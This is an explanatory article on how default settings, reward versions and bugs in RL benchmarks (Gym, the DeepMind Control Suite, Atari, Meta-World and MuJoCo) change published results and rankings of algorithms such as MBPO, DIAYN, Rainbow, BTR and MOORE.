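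The missing termination rule could explain MBPO's failure on the Control Suite's Hopper, but not ALM's. The extra joint or the different form of the reward may have contributed.

Voelcker and colleagues note that a newer model-based method, TD-MPC2, does perform strongly on the Control Suite's Hopper, although its code would have needed substantial changes to handle Gym's early endings. Each algorithm in the comparison came from a different code base, so the results apply to particular implementations and settings, though these are what researchers download and use.

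### Skills that became poses

Voelcker and colleagues also tested Diversity is All You Need (DIAYN), an algorithm published in 2019 that receives no reward from the environment. It is meant to discover skills that might be useful for later tasks. DIAYN trains a policy to behave differently for each skill number, while a second network, the discriminator, predicts the number from the states the agent visits. The agent earns a high reward when the prediction is correct.

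In the original experiments on Gym's Hopper, the robot learned various hopping and other dynamic movements. Voelcker and colleagues trained 20 skills on the Control Suite's Hopper, and most were still poses. In almost all the skills they examined, the robot moved into a position within the first 50 to 100 steps and stayed there for the rest of the episode.

These poses satisfy DIAYN's objective because a discriminator can easily distinguish one fixed position from another. In Gym, many of them would count as falls and end the episode. Voelcker and colleagues conclude that the algorithm needs early termination to behave as intended. Part of what looked like unsupervised discovery therefore came from the designers' rule about falling, which similarly gives information to imitation learners.

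The experiment doesn't prove that termination alone was responsible, because Voelcker and colleagues used their own reimplementation of DIAYN and compared the results with published ones from a different robot. Running the same code on Gym's Hopper with and without termination would isolate the effect of termination.

### Model-based learning across two suites

MBPO and ALM also failed on tasks other than Hopper. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, tested both on six Gym tasks and fifteen Control Suite tasks, with six seeds per task. MBPO consistently matched or outperformed SAC on Gym, but with the same settings it did no better than an untrained policy on six of the Control Suite tasks. ALM failed in a similar way, although it uses a different kind of model and a different method of exploration. Both algorithms learned normally when Barkley and Fridovich-Keil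 removed the model-generated data.

By late 2024, other papers had cited MBPO about a thousand times, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had tested it on the Control Suite. Long computing times may be one reason. The two researchers estimated that one set of their experiments, covering six tasks, would have taken more than 100 days on one graphics processor with the original code. Their faster version took about four days.

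They also concluded that termination alone could not explain the gap. MBPO did relatively well on the Control Suite's Walker, which never terminates, while both algorithms failed on its Humanoid. The two suites also differ in the stiffness and damping of some robots' joints, and in how they calculate motion from one moment to the next.

To find out whether inaccurate predictions were to blame, Barkley and Fridovich-Keil replaced MBPO's learned model with the simulator itself, so that every prediction was correct. The agent could then learn on tasks where it had previously failed, but in four of the six tasks they tried, it still did not consistently learn faster than SAC. They also tried 174 combinations of settings over 441 training runs on two tasks, and none worked reliably. They concluded that the gap was fundamental and that modern techniques could not fix it.

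Barkley and Fridovich-Keil's next paper, *A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (2025), overturned much of that answer and traced most of the failures to two details of MBPO's model. First, the model learns to predict the next state and the reward together, without putting them on a common scale. On the Control Suite's Humanoid, errors in predicting the state far outweighed errors in predicting the reward, and the model predicted rewards close to zero even where the real ones were much higher. About 95% of the training data came from the model, so the agent had little evidence that any behaviour was worthwhile. Second, the model predicts the change in the state instead of the new state itself, which made its predictions less certain on this task.

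The suites also differ in their default reward scale. In Gym's Humanoid, the survival bonus alone is five times the Control Suite's highest reward per step. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil conclude that testing on Gym had hidden the flaw in MBPO.

They corrected both details by rescaling the state and reward separately and predicting the new state directly. Neither change was enough by itself. With both, the algorithm outperformed SAC on five of the seven Control Suite tasks they now counted as failures, and kept MBPO's strong results on Gym. They also tested two later algorithms that use the same kind of model but filter out or penalise uncertain predictions. Both learned the Humanoid standing task only after the same repair, so they had inherited the flaw from MBPO.

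The two remaining failures were both Hopper tasks, standing and hopping. Observations in the Control Suite's Hopper include contact forces, which jump when the foot touches the ground and are hard for this kind of model to predict. Removing those readings let the repaired algorithm match SAC at standing but not at hopping.

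## Lives, repeated actions, time caps and human baselines in Atari games

In Atari games, as in simulated walking, a default setting determines when an episode ends. Other Atari defaults determine how reliably the game carries out the agent's actions and which human player's score counts as 100%. Researchers have measured the effect of several of these settings by changing them and retraining the same agents.

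### An agent that memorises the game

Machado and colleagues describe the Brute, an algorithm that some of them wrote to exploit the console's lack of randomness. The Brute builds a tree of the action sequences it has tried and records the reward at each branch. It needs to try a sequence only once to know what reward it brings. In each episode, the Brute replays the best sequence it has found so far, occasionally taking a random action in case that leads to a better one. It never has to learn what a ball or an enemy looks like. In an early test, it outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

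To counter such memorising, Machado and colleagues introduced sticky actions. At every frame, the environment carries out the agent's chosen action $a$ with probability 0.75, and otherwise repeats the action from the frame before:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 0.75 \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } 0.25 \end{cases}$$

A new action therefore starts on time in 75% of cases, and no more than one frame late in 94%. An agent that responds to the screen can adjust to this short delay, but an agent replaying a memorised sequence cannot. A sequence that changes action 20 times has only a 0.3% chance of running exactly as recorded.

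The table shows average scores after 50 million frames of training, with and without sticky actions. The scores for random play come from Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*

| Game | Random play | Brute | Brute, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 269 | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 414 | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
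| Freeway | 0 | 1.1 | 0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 88 | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute scored about twice as much as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. With sticky actions, the Brute did about as well as random play on all five games, while DQN's scores changed little. On some games, memorising had earned higher scores in the original benchmark than learning to play.

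The DQN paper introduced up to 30 idle moves for the same purpose, but they are less effective. They create at most 31 different openings, after which the game is as predictable as before, and Machado and colleagues note that methods like the Brute still perform well. In Freeway, the idle moves have no effect. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would stop memorising, but it can ruin good play. In Q\*bert, for example, a single wrong move can send the character off the edge of the pyramid. Sticky actions only repeat a move that the agent has already made, and the agent can cancel it by choosing another.

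Sticky actions still make some games harder. A third algorithm in the experiment, which used hand-designed descriptions of the screen, lost 18% of its score on Asterix and 19% on Space Invaders. Castro and colleagues found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of both DQN and Rainbow, a 2018 agent that combines six improvements to DQN, but Rainbow scored higher than DQN with or without them. Sticky actions can therefore preserve the ranking of two learning agents while making their scores impossible to compare with those obtained without sticky actions.

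### The price of a life

Losing a life usually doesn't reduce the score and only interrupts play briefly. The DQN paper ends the training episode when a life is lost, which makes the loss count far more heavily in training.

Suppose an agent earns an average of 0.1 points per decision after clipping, and losing a life stops it from scoring for ten decisions. With γ = 0.99, the interruption reduces its discounted return by about 1 point. This ignores that an agent with fewer lives reaches the end of the game sooner. If the lost life ends the episode, the agent loses all its expected future reward, which is 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 points. Ending the episode when a life is lost therefore makes a life about ten times as valuable to the agent, although the game and its scoring are the same.

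Ending an episode when the agent loses a life can encourage careful play, but Castro and colleagues point out that it also prevents the agent from learning the true consequences of losing a life, such as when a life is worth giving up for a large gain. This hurts performance in some games. In their own tests, averaged over five runs, ending episodes at a lost life improved scores in some of the simpler games. The difference was sometimes large, though it was smaller for DQN than for the newer agents. In 2025, however, Castro found a large effect on DQN itself, also using five seeds.

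Clark, Towers and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond The Rainbow*, tested a related setting called life information. The game continues after a lost life, but the agent's stored experience marks that moment as an ending. This warns the agent about losing lives while still letting it practise the later parts of the game. They trained their own agent, BTR, which adds six more improvements to Rainbow, for 200 million frames on five games that other researchers had selected to represent the full set.

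| Game | BTR without life information | BTR with life information |
|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 168,340 | 445,827 |
| Double Dunk | 23 | 23 |
| Name This Game | 27,917 | 28,834 |
| Phoenix | 427,481 | 589,662 |
| Q\*bert | 42,927 | 130,348 |

Life information roughly tripled the score on Q\*bert and more than doubled it on Battle Zone, but made almost no difference on two other games. BTR's combined score across the five games, where 1 is human level, rose from 7.74 to 12.18. The full version of Rainbow scored 3.58 on the same games, so adding life information raised the score slightly more than switching from Rainbow to BTR did. The exact size of the effect is uncertain with three seeds and five games, but Clark and colleagues conclude that results with and without life information are not comparable.

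Turning off the loss-of-life signal can cause a different problem. In many games the player has to press the fire button to continue after losing a life. Toromanoff and colleagues observed that agents can get stuck at this point and fill their stored experience with useless steps. If a lost life ends the episode and the library presses fire at every reset, the agent never has to learn to press it.

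### Time caps and tied scores

Later papers usually raised the original five-minute cap on Atari games to 30 minutes. In easy games such as Atlantis and Enduro, a trained agent never dies, so it scores about six times as much in 30 minutes as in five.

Capped agents therefore get nearly the same score in these games. Clark and colleagues report Atlantis scores of 843,372 for DQN, 791,393 for Rainbow and 891,773 for BTR. BTR's lead over DQN was only 6%, although BTR is ten years newer and scored 86 times as much on Phoenix. Toromanoff and colleagues found similar ties among three other agents on Atlantis and Video Pinball, and attributed the remaining differences to minor variations in play. As agents improve, they reach the cap in more games, which leaves fewer games that are useful for comparing them.

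A missing or incorrect time cap can also produce an impossible record. As of 2019, the highest published score for Atlantis was 2,311,815, from the paper that introduced PPO. Toromanoff and colleagues think this figure is almost certainly wrong because no agent seems able to score that much in 30 minutes. The paper on C51, another successor to DQN, contained the same mistake and was later corrected.

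The human record for Atlantis is 10,604,840 points. At BTR's scoring rate, an agent would need about six hours to match it, so an agent with a 30-minute cap falls short even if it plays perfectly. Toromanoff and colleagues argue that games should have no cap, and they tested this with Rainbow-IQN, their extension of Rainbow. It beat the human record in no games with a five-minute cap, one with a 30-minute cap, and four with no cap. In Asteroids, Rainbow-IQN was still playing after 100 hours in all five training runs, while Rainbow did not last that long in any.

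Long games also exposed faults in the emulator. Battle Zone sometimes froze, and 20 hours of random actions neither ended the game nor earned a point. Toromanoff and colleagues dealt with this by ending a game after five minutes without reward. In Asterix, when the score reaches one million, the emulator gives a reward of minus one million, which returns the score to zero. A nearly perfect agent can therefore finish with any score between zero and one million, and may appear to have lost to a weaker agent.

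That rule still lets an agent continue as long as it keeps collecting something. In Bank Heist, they saw an agent keep picking up the same reappearing bonus until time ran out. Fan (2021), in *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari*, objects to unlimited games partly because agents in Kangaroo can circle forever, and prefers a 30-minute cap that requires agents to score quickly. Unlimited play favours endurance, as the survival bonus does for walking robots, while a cap favours fast scoring, and the games themselves do not determine which a benchmark should measure.

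### Rewards that discourage a strike

Clipping also means that an agent learns to maximize something other than its score. In Bowling, a strike earns more points than a single pin, but an agent whose rewards are clipped receives 1 for either. According to Toromanoff and colleagues, agents learn to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time, which is the best policy under the clipped reward. BTR scored 63 points, the most of any agent that Clark and colleagues compare. A human tester scored 160, and a perfect game is worth 300.

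A low score in Bowling is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm cannot learn the game. To test that, a researcher would have to train the algorithm on the real points.

### Which human counts as 100%

Atari scores range from a few dozen in Freeway to millions in Video Pinball, so researchers rescale them before combining games. The usual formula is

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}},$$

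where each term is a score on the same game. Random play gets 0%, and an agent that matches the human gets 100%. The human, as Castro notes, is the games tester whom Mnih and colleagues employed for the DQN paper.

Toromanoff and colleagues compared this tester's scores with the best human scores on Twin Galaxies, a website for video-game records. The last column below gives those records on the usual scale.

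| Game | Random play | Tester | World record | Record on the usual scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.01 | 29.6 | 38 | 128% |
| Private Eye | 34 | 69,571 | 101,800 | 146% |
| Breakout | 1.5 | 30.5 | 864 | 2,974% |
| Space Invaders | 136 | 1,669 | 621,535 | about 40,500% |
| Video Pinball | 15,721 | 17,668 | 89,218,328 | about 4,580,000% |

Across the games, the world records had a median of about 4,400% of the tester's level and a mean of about 99,300%. Rainbow's published scores had a median of 200% and a mean of 800%. On the typical game, Rainbow was about twice as good as the tester but far worse than the best human player. An agent could therefore be called superhuman for beating the tester while still scoring below the world record. BTR's score of 682 on Breakout, for example, is about 2,350% of the tester's level but only 79% of the record's.

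In some games, even an agent that does nothing outscores the human tester. In Tennis, random play scores about −24 and the tester scored −8. An agent that never serves finishes with 0, which the formula converts to 153%. Rainbow scored 0 on Tennis, to the nearest point, in the results from Clark and colleagues. In Double Dunk, the tester beat random play by less than two points, so a score of 0 converts to more than 1,000%. Clark and colleagues used human and random scores rounded to whole numbers, which lowers that figure to 633%.

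World records also have drawbacks as a baseline. Three of the 61 games in the comparison had no registered record, and Toromanoff and colleagues had to estimate some others from measures such as distance travelled. A record is the best of many attempts by enthusiasts, some of whom played for hours. It is the right standard for claiming that an agent has beaten the best human, but a harsh one for claiming that it plays competently.

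Fan adds that a fair comparison should consider practice time. Agent57 outscored the human tester on all 57 games in a common version of the benchmark, but it needed about 100 billion frames, or more than 52 years of play, instead of the usual 38 days. Even with such long training, the agents in Fan's review had left at least 35 world records unbroken.

Changing the human baseline can change which agent comes out ahead overall, because it changes how much each game counts. The winner of each game stays the same. Moving from the tester to the world record divides scores on Freeway by about 1.3 and scores on Space Invaders by about 400. In Fan's review, the agent MuZero had a much higher median score than GDI-H³ when the tester was the baseline, but a lower one when world records were. Fan helped develop GDI-H³, which also led on several of the measures the review recommends. This is a reason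 to look at the scores for individual games as well, though it does not make the calculations wrong.

### Reporting the best checkpoint

The DQN paper also reported the score of the agent's best version, chosen from tests at intervals during training. Many later papers followed this precedent.

Reporting only an algorithm's best score hides unstable learning. In Centipede, one algorithm that Machado and colleagues trained reached a high score early and then lost most of its ability. DQN reached a much lower best score but kept more of what it had learned.

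The practice also inflates scores, because the best of many noisy measurements is likely to be a lucky one. Suppose an agent's true average stays at 100 throughout training, and each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The best of 20 measurements will be about 119 on average, and the best of 200 about 127. An agent can therefore appear to improve because its developers tested it more often.

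Retesting the chosen version in new games removes this bias. Machado and colleagues recommend the simpler approach of reporting the average of the last 100 training episodes at fixed points, such as after 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. An agent then has to play well while it is learning, and a collapse late in training lowers its score. Clark and colleagues still followed the older practice when they tested BTR. They measured it after every million frames and used the best result for each game in their headline score, describing this as standard.

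### Rainbow under different settings

To test the combined effect of these choices, Toromanoff and colleagues retrained Rainbow with sticky actions, no signal for lost lives, and all 18 of the console's actions available in every game. The original agent could choose only from the actions with a distinct effect in each game, which gave it some knowledge of the controls. In 2025, Castro found that the choice of action set can also have a large effect on DQN's scores.

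In 30-minute games, with world records counted as 100%, the original Rainbow had a median score of 4.20% and the retrained agent had 2.61%. The mean fell from 24.10% to 17.09%, and the number of games in which Rainbow beat the record fell from two to one. The new settings thus reduced Rainbow's median by 1.59 points, almost as much as the 1.8 points its six improvements had added over DQN when Toromanoff and colleagues compared the two agents under the same settings.

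Ignoring this difference can make a new agent look worse than the one it improves on. Under the new settings and with 30-minute games, Rainbow-IQN had a median of 2.81%, compared with 2.61% for the retrained Rainbow and 4.20% from the original Rainbow paper. A researcher who compared Rainbow-IQN's new score with Rainbow's published one would have concluded that the extension made the agent worse.

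Toromanoff and colleagues trained each agent on most games with only one seed, because one game took almost a week and the full set took about a year of processor time. They used five seeds on 14 of the 61 games, where the median had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points between runs. If the full set varies about as much, chance is unlikely to explain a drop of 1.59. But they chose those 14 games partly because the first runs of Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN had differed on them, so those games may not be typical.

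The experiment also changed three settings at once, so it cannot show which mattered most. The tests of life information on BTR make the signal for lost lives a plausible candidate, at least in some games. The original paper reported scores from its best checkpoints, while the retrained scores were averages over 100 consecutive training episodes, so some of the drop may have come from how the agent was measured rather than how it learned. The comparison with DQN used five-minute games, so the 1.8 and 1.59 points come from slightly different tests.

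### Averaging over games

Researchers usually summarise dozens of normalised scores in one number. A single game can dominate the mean, as Zaxxon did in the first Atari benchmarks. Video Pinball alone accounts for more than three-quarters of the mean for the list of world records. The median is the middle score, so it ignores how well or badly an agent does on the other games. In 2021, Rishabh Agarwal and colleagues recommended the interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

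These measures can rank the same agents differently. The table gives human-normalised scores, where 1 is the tester's level, calculated from results Clark and colleagues report for the full version of Rainbow and a faster variant, FE-Rainbow.

| | Rainbow | FE-Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Battle Zone | 1.71 | 3.17 |
| Double Dunk | 6.33 | 6.00 |
| Name This Game | 1.88 | 3.04 |
| Phoenix | 16.63 | 9.29 |
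| Q\*bert | 2.53 | 1.92 |
| **Mean** | 5.82 | 4.68 |
| **Median** | 2.53 | 3.17 |
| **Interquartile mean** | 3.58 | 4.07 |

Rainbow has the higher mean and wins three of the five games, but FE-Rainbow has the higher median and interquartile mean. Rainbow's advantage in the mean comes mostly from Phoenix, which the interquartile mean leaves out. With five scores, it drops the best and the worst and averages the other three. (FE-Rainbow also trained with life information and for only 10 million frames, so none of these summaries is a clean comparison of the algorithms.)

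How large an achievement looks also depends on the summary statistic. For the same BTR runs on 60 games, the mean is 21.6, the interquartile mean 7.4 and the median 4.7. All three are well above the human level set by the tester, but a writer could describe BTR as about five times as good as a human using the median, or more than twenty times as good using the mean.

The interquartile mean is less sensitive to extreme scores, but it still depends on which games a paper includes. Castro compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of Atari games, with five seeds per game, and found that the ranking could change dramatically from one subset to another. He recommends that researchers rely less on combined scores and examine results game by game. Per-game results take more space, but they show whether an improvement is widespread or comes from one or two games.

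### Settings in recent work

Researchers have adopted only some of these recommendations. The table compares the settings in the original Rainbow paper, two proposed standards, and Clark and colleagues' main results for BTR.

| Setting | Rainbow (2018) | Machado and colleagues | Toromanoff and colleagues | Clark and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Lost life counts as an ending in training | yes | no | no | no |
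| Longest game | 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 100 hours | 30 minutes |
| Reported score | best checkpoint | last 100 training episodes | 100 consecutive training episodes | best checkpoint |

The Arcade Learning Environment now turns sticky actions on by default, with the probability of 0.25 that Machado and colleagues proposed. According to Castro's 2025 list, its other defaults include a 30-minute cap and the reduced set of actions. A researcher who keeps these defaults therefore follows the advice on sticky actions but not the advice to make all 18 actions available.

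Some recent papers still use information about lives. PQN, an agent from 2024, reached an interquartile mean of 3.86 on the five-game set with life information and 400 million frames of training. For comparison, Clark and colleagues retrained BTR with life information for 200 million frames and obtained 12.18, about three times PQN's score. BTR's standard score of 7.74 is only about twice PQN's. PQN took about two hours to train, compared with 22 for BTR on the same type of processor, so it may still be the better choice for someone with little computing time.

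## Rewards that changed while the benchmark kept its name

Researchers who compare a new result with a published one also need to know whether the benchmark changed between the two. In 2021, the developers of Meta-World replaced the rewards for all of its simulated robot-arm tasks. Later papers listed scores from before the change alongside scores from after it, and one method's apparent lead over another came mostly from the difference in rewards.

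### Fifty tasks and two reward functions

Meta-World has 50 tasks for a simulated Sawyer robot arm, such as closing a door, opening a drawer, or picking up an object and placing it at a goal. An action is four numbers, three that move the gripper and one that opens or closes its fingers. An observation is 39 numbers in the same format for every task, so a single network can attempt all of them.

In multi-task learning, researchers train and test an agent on the same 10 or 50 tasks (MT10 and MT50). In meta-learning, they train it on 10 or 45 tasks (ML10 and ML45) so that it can adapt quickly to five it has never seen. Papers report the success rate, the percentage of attempts in which the arm completes the task. The reward affects this figure only through what the agent learns, so readers can't tell from a table of success rates which reward the agents trained on.

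The developers based the original rewards, now called V1, on a single task in which the arm carries an object past a wall. The reward guided the gripper through a fixed sequence: move above the object, descend, close, rise high enough to clear the wall, move above the goal and descend again. For other tasks, the developers removed the steps that did not apply. *Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas et al., 2025) reports that this worked reasonably well for some tasks, but in others an agent could optimise the reward and still rarely succeed. In the pick-and-place task, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step when the arm succeeds.

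For V2, the developers wrote mostly separate rewards for the 50 tasks. Each reward combines several conditions, such as whether the gripper holds the object. A condition contributes 1 when the arm meets it and less the further the arm is from meeting it. The developers multiplied the result by 10 because PPO seemed to learn better that way. V2 rewards therefore stay between 0 and 10. The developers wanted PPO to be able to solve each task within 20 million steps, and it reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 tasks.

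Meta-World's developers also wanted all tasks to have rewards of similar size. Earlier research had found that differences in reward scale make multi-task learning much harder, and they wanted the benchmark to emphasize that difficulty less. In the launch notice for Meta-World V2, they explained that V1 users could not tell whether a method failed because learning many tasks together is hard or because the individual tasks were hard. V2 was therefore a deliberate improvement, but it also changed which abilities the benchmark tests.

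### How the change went unnoticed

Meta-World's developers announced V2 on their mailing list. They "softly released" it in March 2021 and launched it officially later that year, adding the new results to an updated version of their original paper. The two versions of that paper therefore report baseline scores from different rewards. McLean and colleagues nevertheless describe the changes to Meta-World as undocumented, and write that V2 replaced V1 "at some point".

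Researchers who didn't see the mailing list could easily overlook the change. Meta-World had no regular releases, and its developers told users to download the latest code, so the rewards in a study depended on when the researchers had last downloaded it. Individual task names ended in "v1" or "v2", but the sets of tasks were still called MT10 and MT50.

The rewards were not the only thing to change. Meta-World's *MetaWorld Updates* (2020) lists earlier revisions that the developers made to bring the code closer to the published experiments:

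- In January 2020, they corrected a drawer-closing task that sometimes set goals the arm could not reach.
- In March, they stopped reporting the time limit as a termination, the cause of the faulty learning targets in Gym.
- In May, they fixed the goals in MT10 and MT50, which had previously changed at every reset.
- In September, they raised the time limit for many tasks from 150 to 200 steps, which gave agents a third more time to succeed.

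An MT10 score from April 2020 and one from October 2020 could thus come from different tasks, even though the rewards were still V1.

Some researchers did notice the new rewards. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) reported baseline scores that differed from those in the original Meta-World paper and attributed the difference to V2, which followed complaints about V1 on GitHub. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning Based on Self-Supervised Task Representation Learning* (2023) mainly used V2, but also tested its method on V1 because results for an earlier method, VariBAD, existed only for V1.

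In both announcements, the developers had advised users to rerun baseline experiments instead of relying on published curves, but reruns take time. On a fast graphics processor, McLean and colleagues' experiments took about 6 hours for MT10 and 25 hours for MT50. If those times are for single runs, testing one rival method on MT50 with ten random seeds would take the same processor more than ten days.

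### A 17-point lead disappears

*Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts* (2023) introduced MOORE and compared it with published methods. MOORE trains several networks, or experts, to represent a task in different ways, then combines their outputs. Two of the published methods also share parts of a network between tasks. Soft Modularization divides the network into modules and learns how much each task should use each one. PaCo learns a common set of parameters, which each task combines using its own weights.

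McLean and colleagues reimplemented all three methods and trained them on both sets of rewards. They ran each method with ten seeds and summarised the results with the interquartile mean. The table gives success rates as percentages, with the published figures as they appeared in the MOORE paper.

| Method | Rewards behind published score | MT10, published | MT10, V1 rerun | MT10, V2 rerun | MT50, published | MT50, V1 rerun | MT50, V2 rerun |
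|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

The published MT10 scores put MOORE 17 points ahead of Soft Modularization. When both were trained on V2, Soft Modularization was 1.7 points ahead, too small a difference to show that it is better. Most of the change came from Soft Modularization, which scored 13 points more on V2 than in its published result, and the rest from MOORE, which scored 5.5 points less in the rerun. Even if MOORE's published score of 88.7 is right, its lead over Soft Modularization on V2 would be less than four points.

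The V1 reruns of Soft Modularization are within half a point of its published scores on both sets of tasks. This is strong evidence that the reimplementation is faithful and that the published scores came from V1.

On MT10, Soft Modularization scores highest under both the V1 and V2 rewards, followed by MOORE and then PaCo. In the published scores, Soft Modularization comes last of the three. Adding a fixed number of points to the V1 score would not have corrected the published table, because the change from V1 to V2 raised the three methods' scores by different amounts (13.5, 21.8 and 47.4 points).

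The V1 reruns may be unfair to PaCo and MOORE. McLean and colleagues took each method's settings from its original paper, so these two ran on V1 with settings from V2 experiments. Soft Modularization, if anything, had the equivalent disadvantage in the V2 reruns, which makes its score there more convincing.

PaCo's results are harder to explain. *PaCo* (2022) reported 85.4 for its own method and 63.0 for Soft Modularization, a lead of 22 points. In the V2 reruns, PaCo was 11 points behind Soft Modularization. PaCo's score was also about 12 points lower than published, so the reward version cannot account for the whole reversal. In a separate replication table, McLean and colleagues give PaCo's published score as 71.6 and count their 73.6 as a match.

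The MT50 comparison is also less certain, because McLean and colleagues give MOORE's V2 score as 65.3 in one table and 72.0 in another. MOORE and Soft Modularization are practically equal if the first figure is right, but MOORE leads by about six points if the second is.

They could not reproduce the published results for PCGrad, a method that adjusts the learning updates when two tasks pull the network in opposite directions. The published scores were 90 on MT10 and 70 on MT50, but their version reached 70.5 and 45.8 on V1, similar to what another group had found. They suspect that the original experiments used an early version of Meta-World that is no longer available. If so, nobody can check the published scores.

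### Why reward size matters

Soft Modularization, PaCo and MOORE all build on SAC, which learns a Q-function, an estimate of the return that will follow each possible action. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an arm that has succeeded and keeps collecting 1,200 points per step has a discounted return of 1,200/(1 − 0.99) = 120,000, compared with 1,000 at 10 points per step.

Large values are a problem when one network learns several tasks whose rewards differ in size. Suppose success earns a reward of 1,200 per step in one task and 10 in another, which gives long-run values of 120,000 and 1,000. If the network's estimates of these values are both 10% too low, the errors are 12,000 and 100. Learning algorithms of this kind usually minimise the squared error, so the first task contributes 14,400 times as much to the training loss as the second. Training then changes the network almost entirely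 to suit the first task, even if this makes its estimates for the second one worse.

McLean and colleagues trained a multi-task version of SAC on MT10 with each set of rewards. With the V2 rewards, the Q-function's loss was much lower and the success rate was higher. They conclude that V2 probably helps because rewards of similar size make the Q-function easier to learn.

The lower loss is weak evidence for this explanation, because dividing every reward by 120 would also divide the squared error by 14,400 without making the predictions more accurate relative to the size of the rewards. V2 also changed what the arm is rewarded for, and some V1 rewards had not led to success even when an agent optimised them. Training on V1 rewards rescaled to a common range would separate the effect of reward scale from the effect of changing what is rewarded.

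The change affected two meta-learning algorithms differently. Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML) learns starting weights that a few updates can adapt to a new task. RL² trains a network that takes its own recent observations, actions and rewards as input and adapts as it goes along. McLean and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between MAML on V1, MAML on V2 and RL² on V2, but RL² did far worse on V1.

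Both algorithms learn by making an action more likely when its result is better than expected. The implementations that McLean and colleagues used estimate the expected return with a simple linear formula, refit to each batch of experience. They don't need a network that gradually learns to predict values in the tens of thousands, which may be why MAML worked with V1.

RL² has an additional problem because its network takes past rewards as inputs. In V1, a raw reward of up to 1,200 enters the network alongside much smaller numbers, such as the gripper's coordinates, and McLean and colleagues think this is why RL² failed to learn. Their V1 result for RL² matches the one in the original Meta-World paper. Someone who knew only the V1 results could have concluded that RL² was worse at meta-learning than MAML, when it may only have needed its inputs rescaled.

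Meta-World now lets users choose either set of rewards through an option described in the Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions*. McLean and colleagues published their comparison in May 2025, about four years after V2 appeared.

### Faults in the MuJoCo robots

The Meta-World developers changed their rewards on purpose, but in Gym's walking-robot tasks the rewards or the physics changed because of bugs, some of which lasted through several versions.

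| Fault | Robots | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Contact forces always zero | Ant, Humanoid | 2 and 3, with MuJoCo 2.0 |
| Contact cost always zero | Humanoid | 4 |
| Survival bonus on the step when the robot falls | Hopper, Walker2d, Ant, Humanoid | up to 4 |
| Different friction on the two feet | Walker2d | up to 4 |

The GitHub user pratikac reported the first fault in *Contact forces are zero in Ant-v2/v3*. The last 84 of the 111 numbers in Ant's observations were always zero. They should have recorded the forces on the robot's body, and some should have been above zero because the robot was touching the ground. Another user found the same fault in Humanoid and pointed out that it also changed the reward, since the reward for both robots includes a contact penalty that depends on these forces.

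In Ant, the missing contact penalty made little difference to the score, because it comes to at most about 40 points in an episode of 1,000 steps, while good agents score several thousand. The missing observations may have mattered more, because the agent no longer received information about its feet touching the ground. But the task might have been easier for an algorithm that had trouble with large numbers of inputs, since 84 of them were constant.

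Users in the same discussion disagreed about what the fault meant for published research. One argued that scores from different MuJoCo versions were not comparable, but that comparing two algorithms was still valid if both used the same version. Another worried that one algorithm might win under MuJoCo 2.0 and the other under 1.5, so a series of papers could agree on a ranking that depended on the fault. No one in the discussion tested this.

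The Gym maintainers responded by restricting these environments to older versions of MuJoCo, although users could override the restriction. The label "Ant-v2" had not changed, so it could refer to a robot with or without contact forces, and a reader would need to know the MuJoCo version to tell which.

In version 4, released in 2022 with a new MuJoCo interface, Humanoid's contact cost was again always zero. The corrected version 5 came out in October 2024, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Release Notes*.

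### A bonus for falling

The Farama Foundation reports that agents learned faster once version 5 stopped giving the survival bonus on the step when a robot falls, and links the correction to a report on GitHub.

The effect on the best policy is small. Consider only the survival bonus, and suppose that a Hopper can either fall now or stay up for $k$ steps and then fall. With the correct reward, staying up is worth

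$$1+\gamma+\cdots+\gamma^{k-1}$$

more than falling now. With the fault, the robot receives 1 point for falling now, or $k+1$ points in all if it first stays up for $k$ steps. The advantage of staying up becomes

$$\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots+\gamma^{k},$$

which is exactly γ times the correct amount. At γ = 0.99, the fault weakens the incentive to stay up by only 1%.

The fault barely changes the best policy, but it may slow learning by delaying the first sign that something has gone wrong. With the correct reward, the agent loses the bonus on the step when the robot falls. With the fault, it receives the same bonus on that step as on any other. It can then recognise the fall as a loss only from the future reward it misses, which an untrained value network can't yet estimate well.

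### One foot with more grip

In Walker2d, the left foot had a friction coefficient of 1.9 and the right foot 0.9. Under the same weight, the left foot could push about twice as hard along the ground before slipping. Version 5 gives both feet a coefficient of 1.9.

The difference between the robot's feet may have encouraged agents to push off mainly with the left leg, although the task was only to walk forward. An uneven gait in earlier results could therefore have come from the feet as well as the learning algorithm. The difference also made the simulated robot a questionable test for methods that assume the left and right legs are interchangeable.

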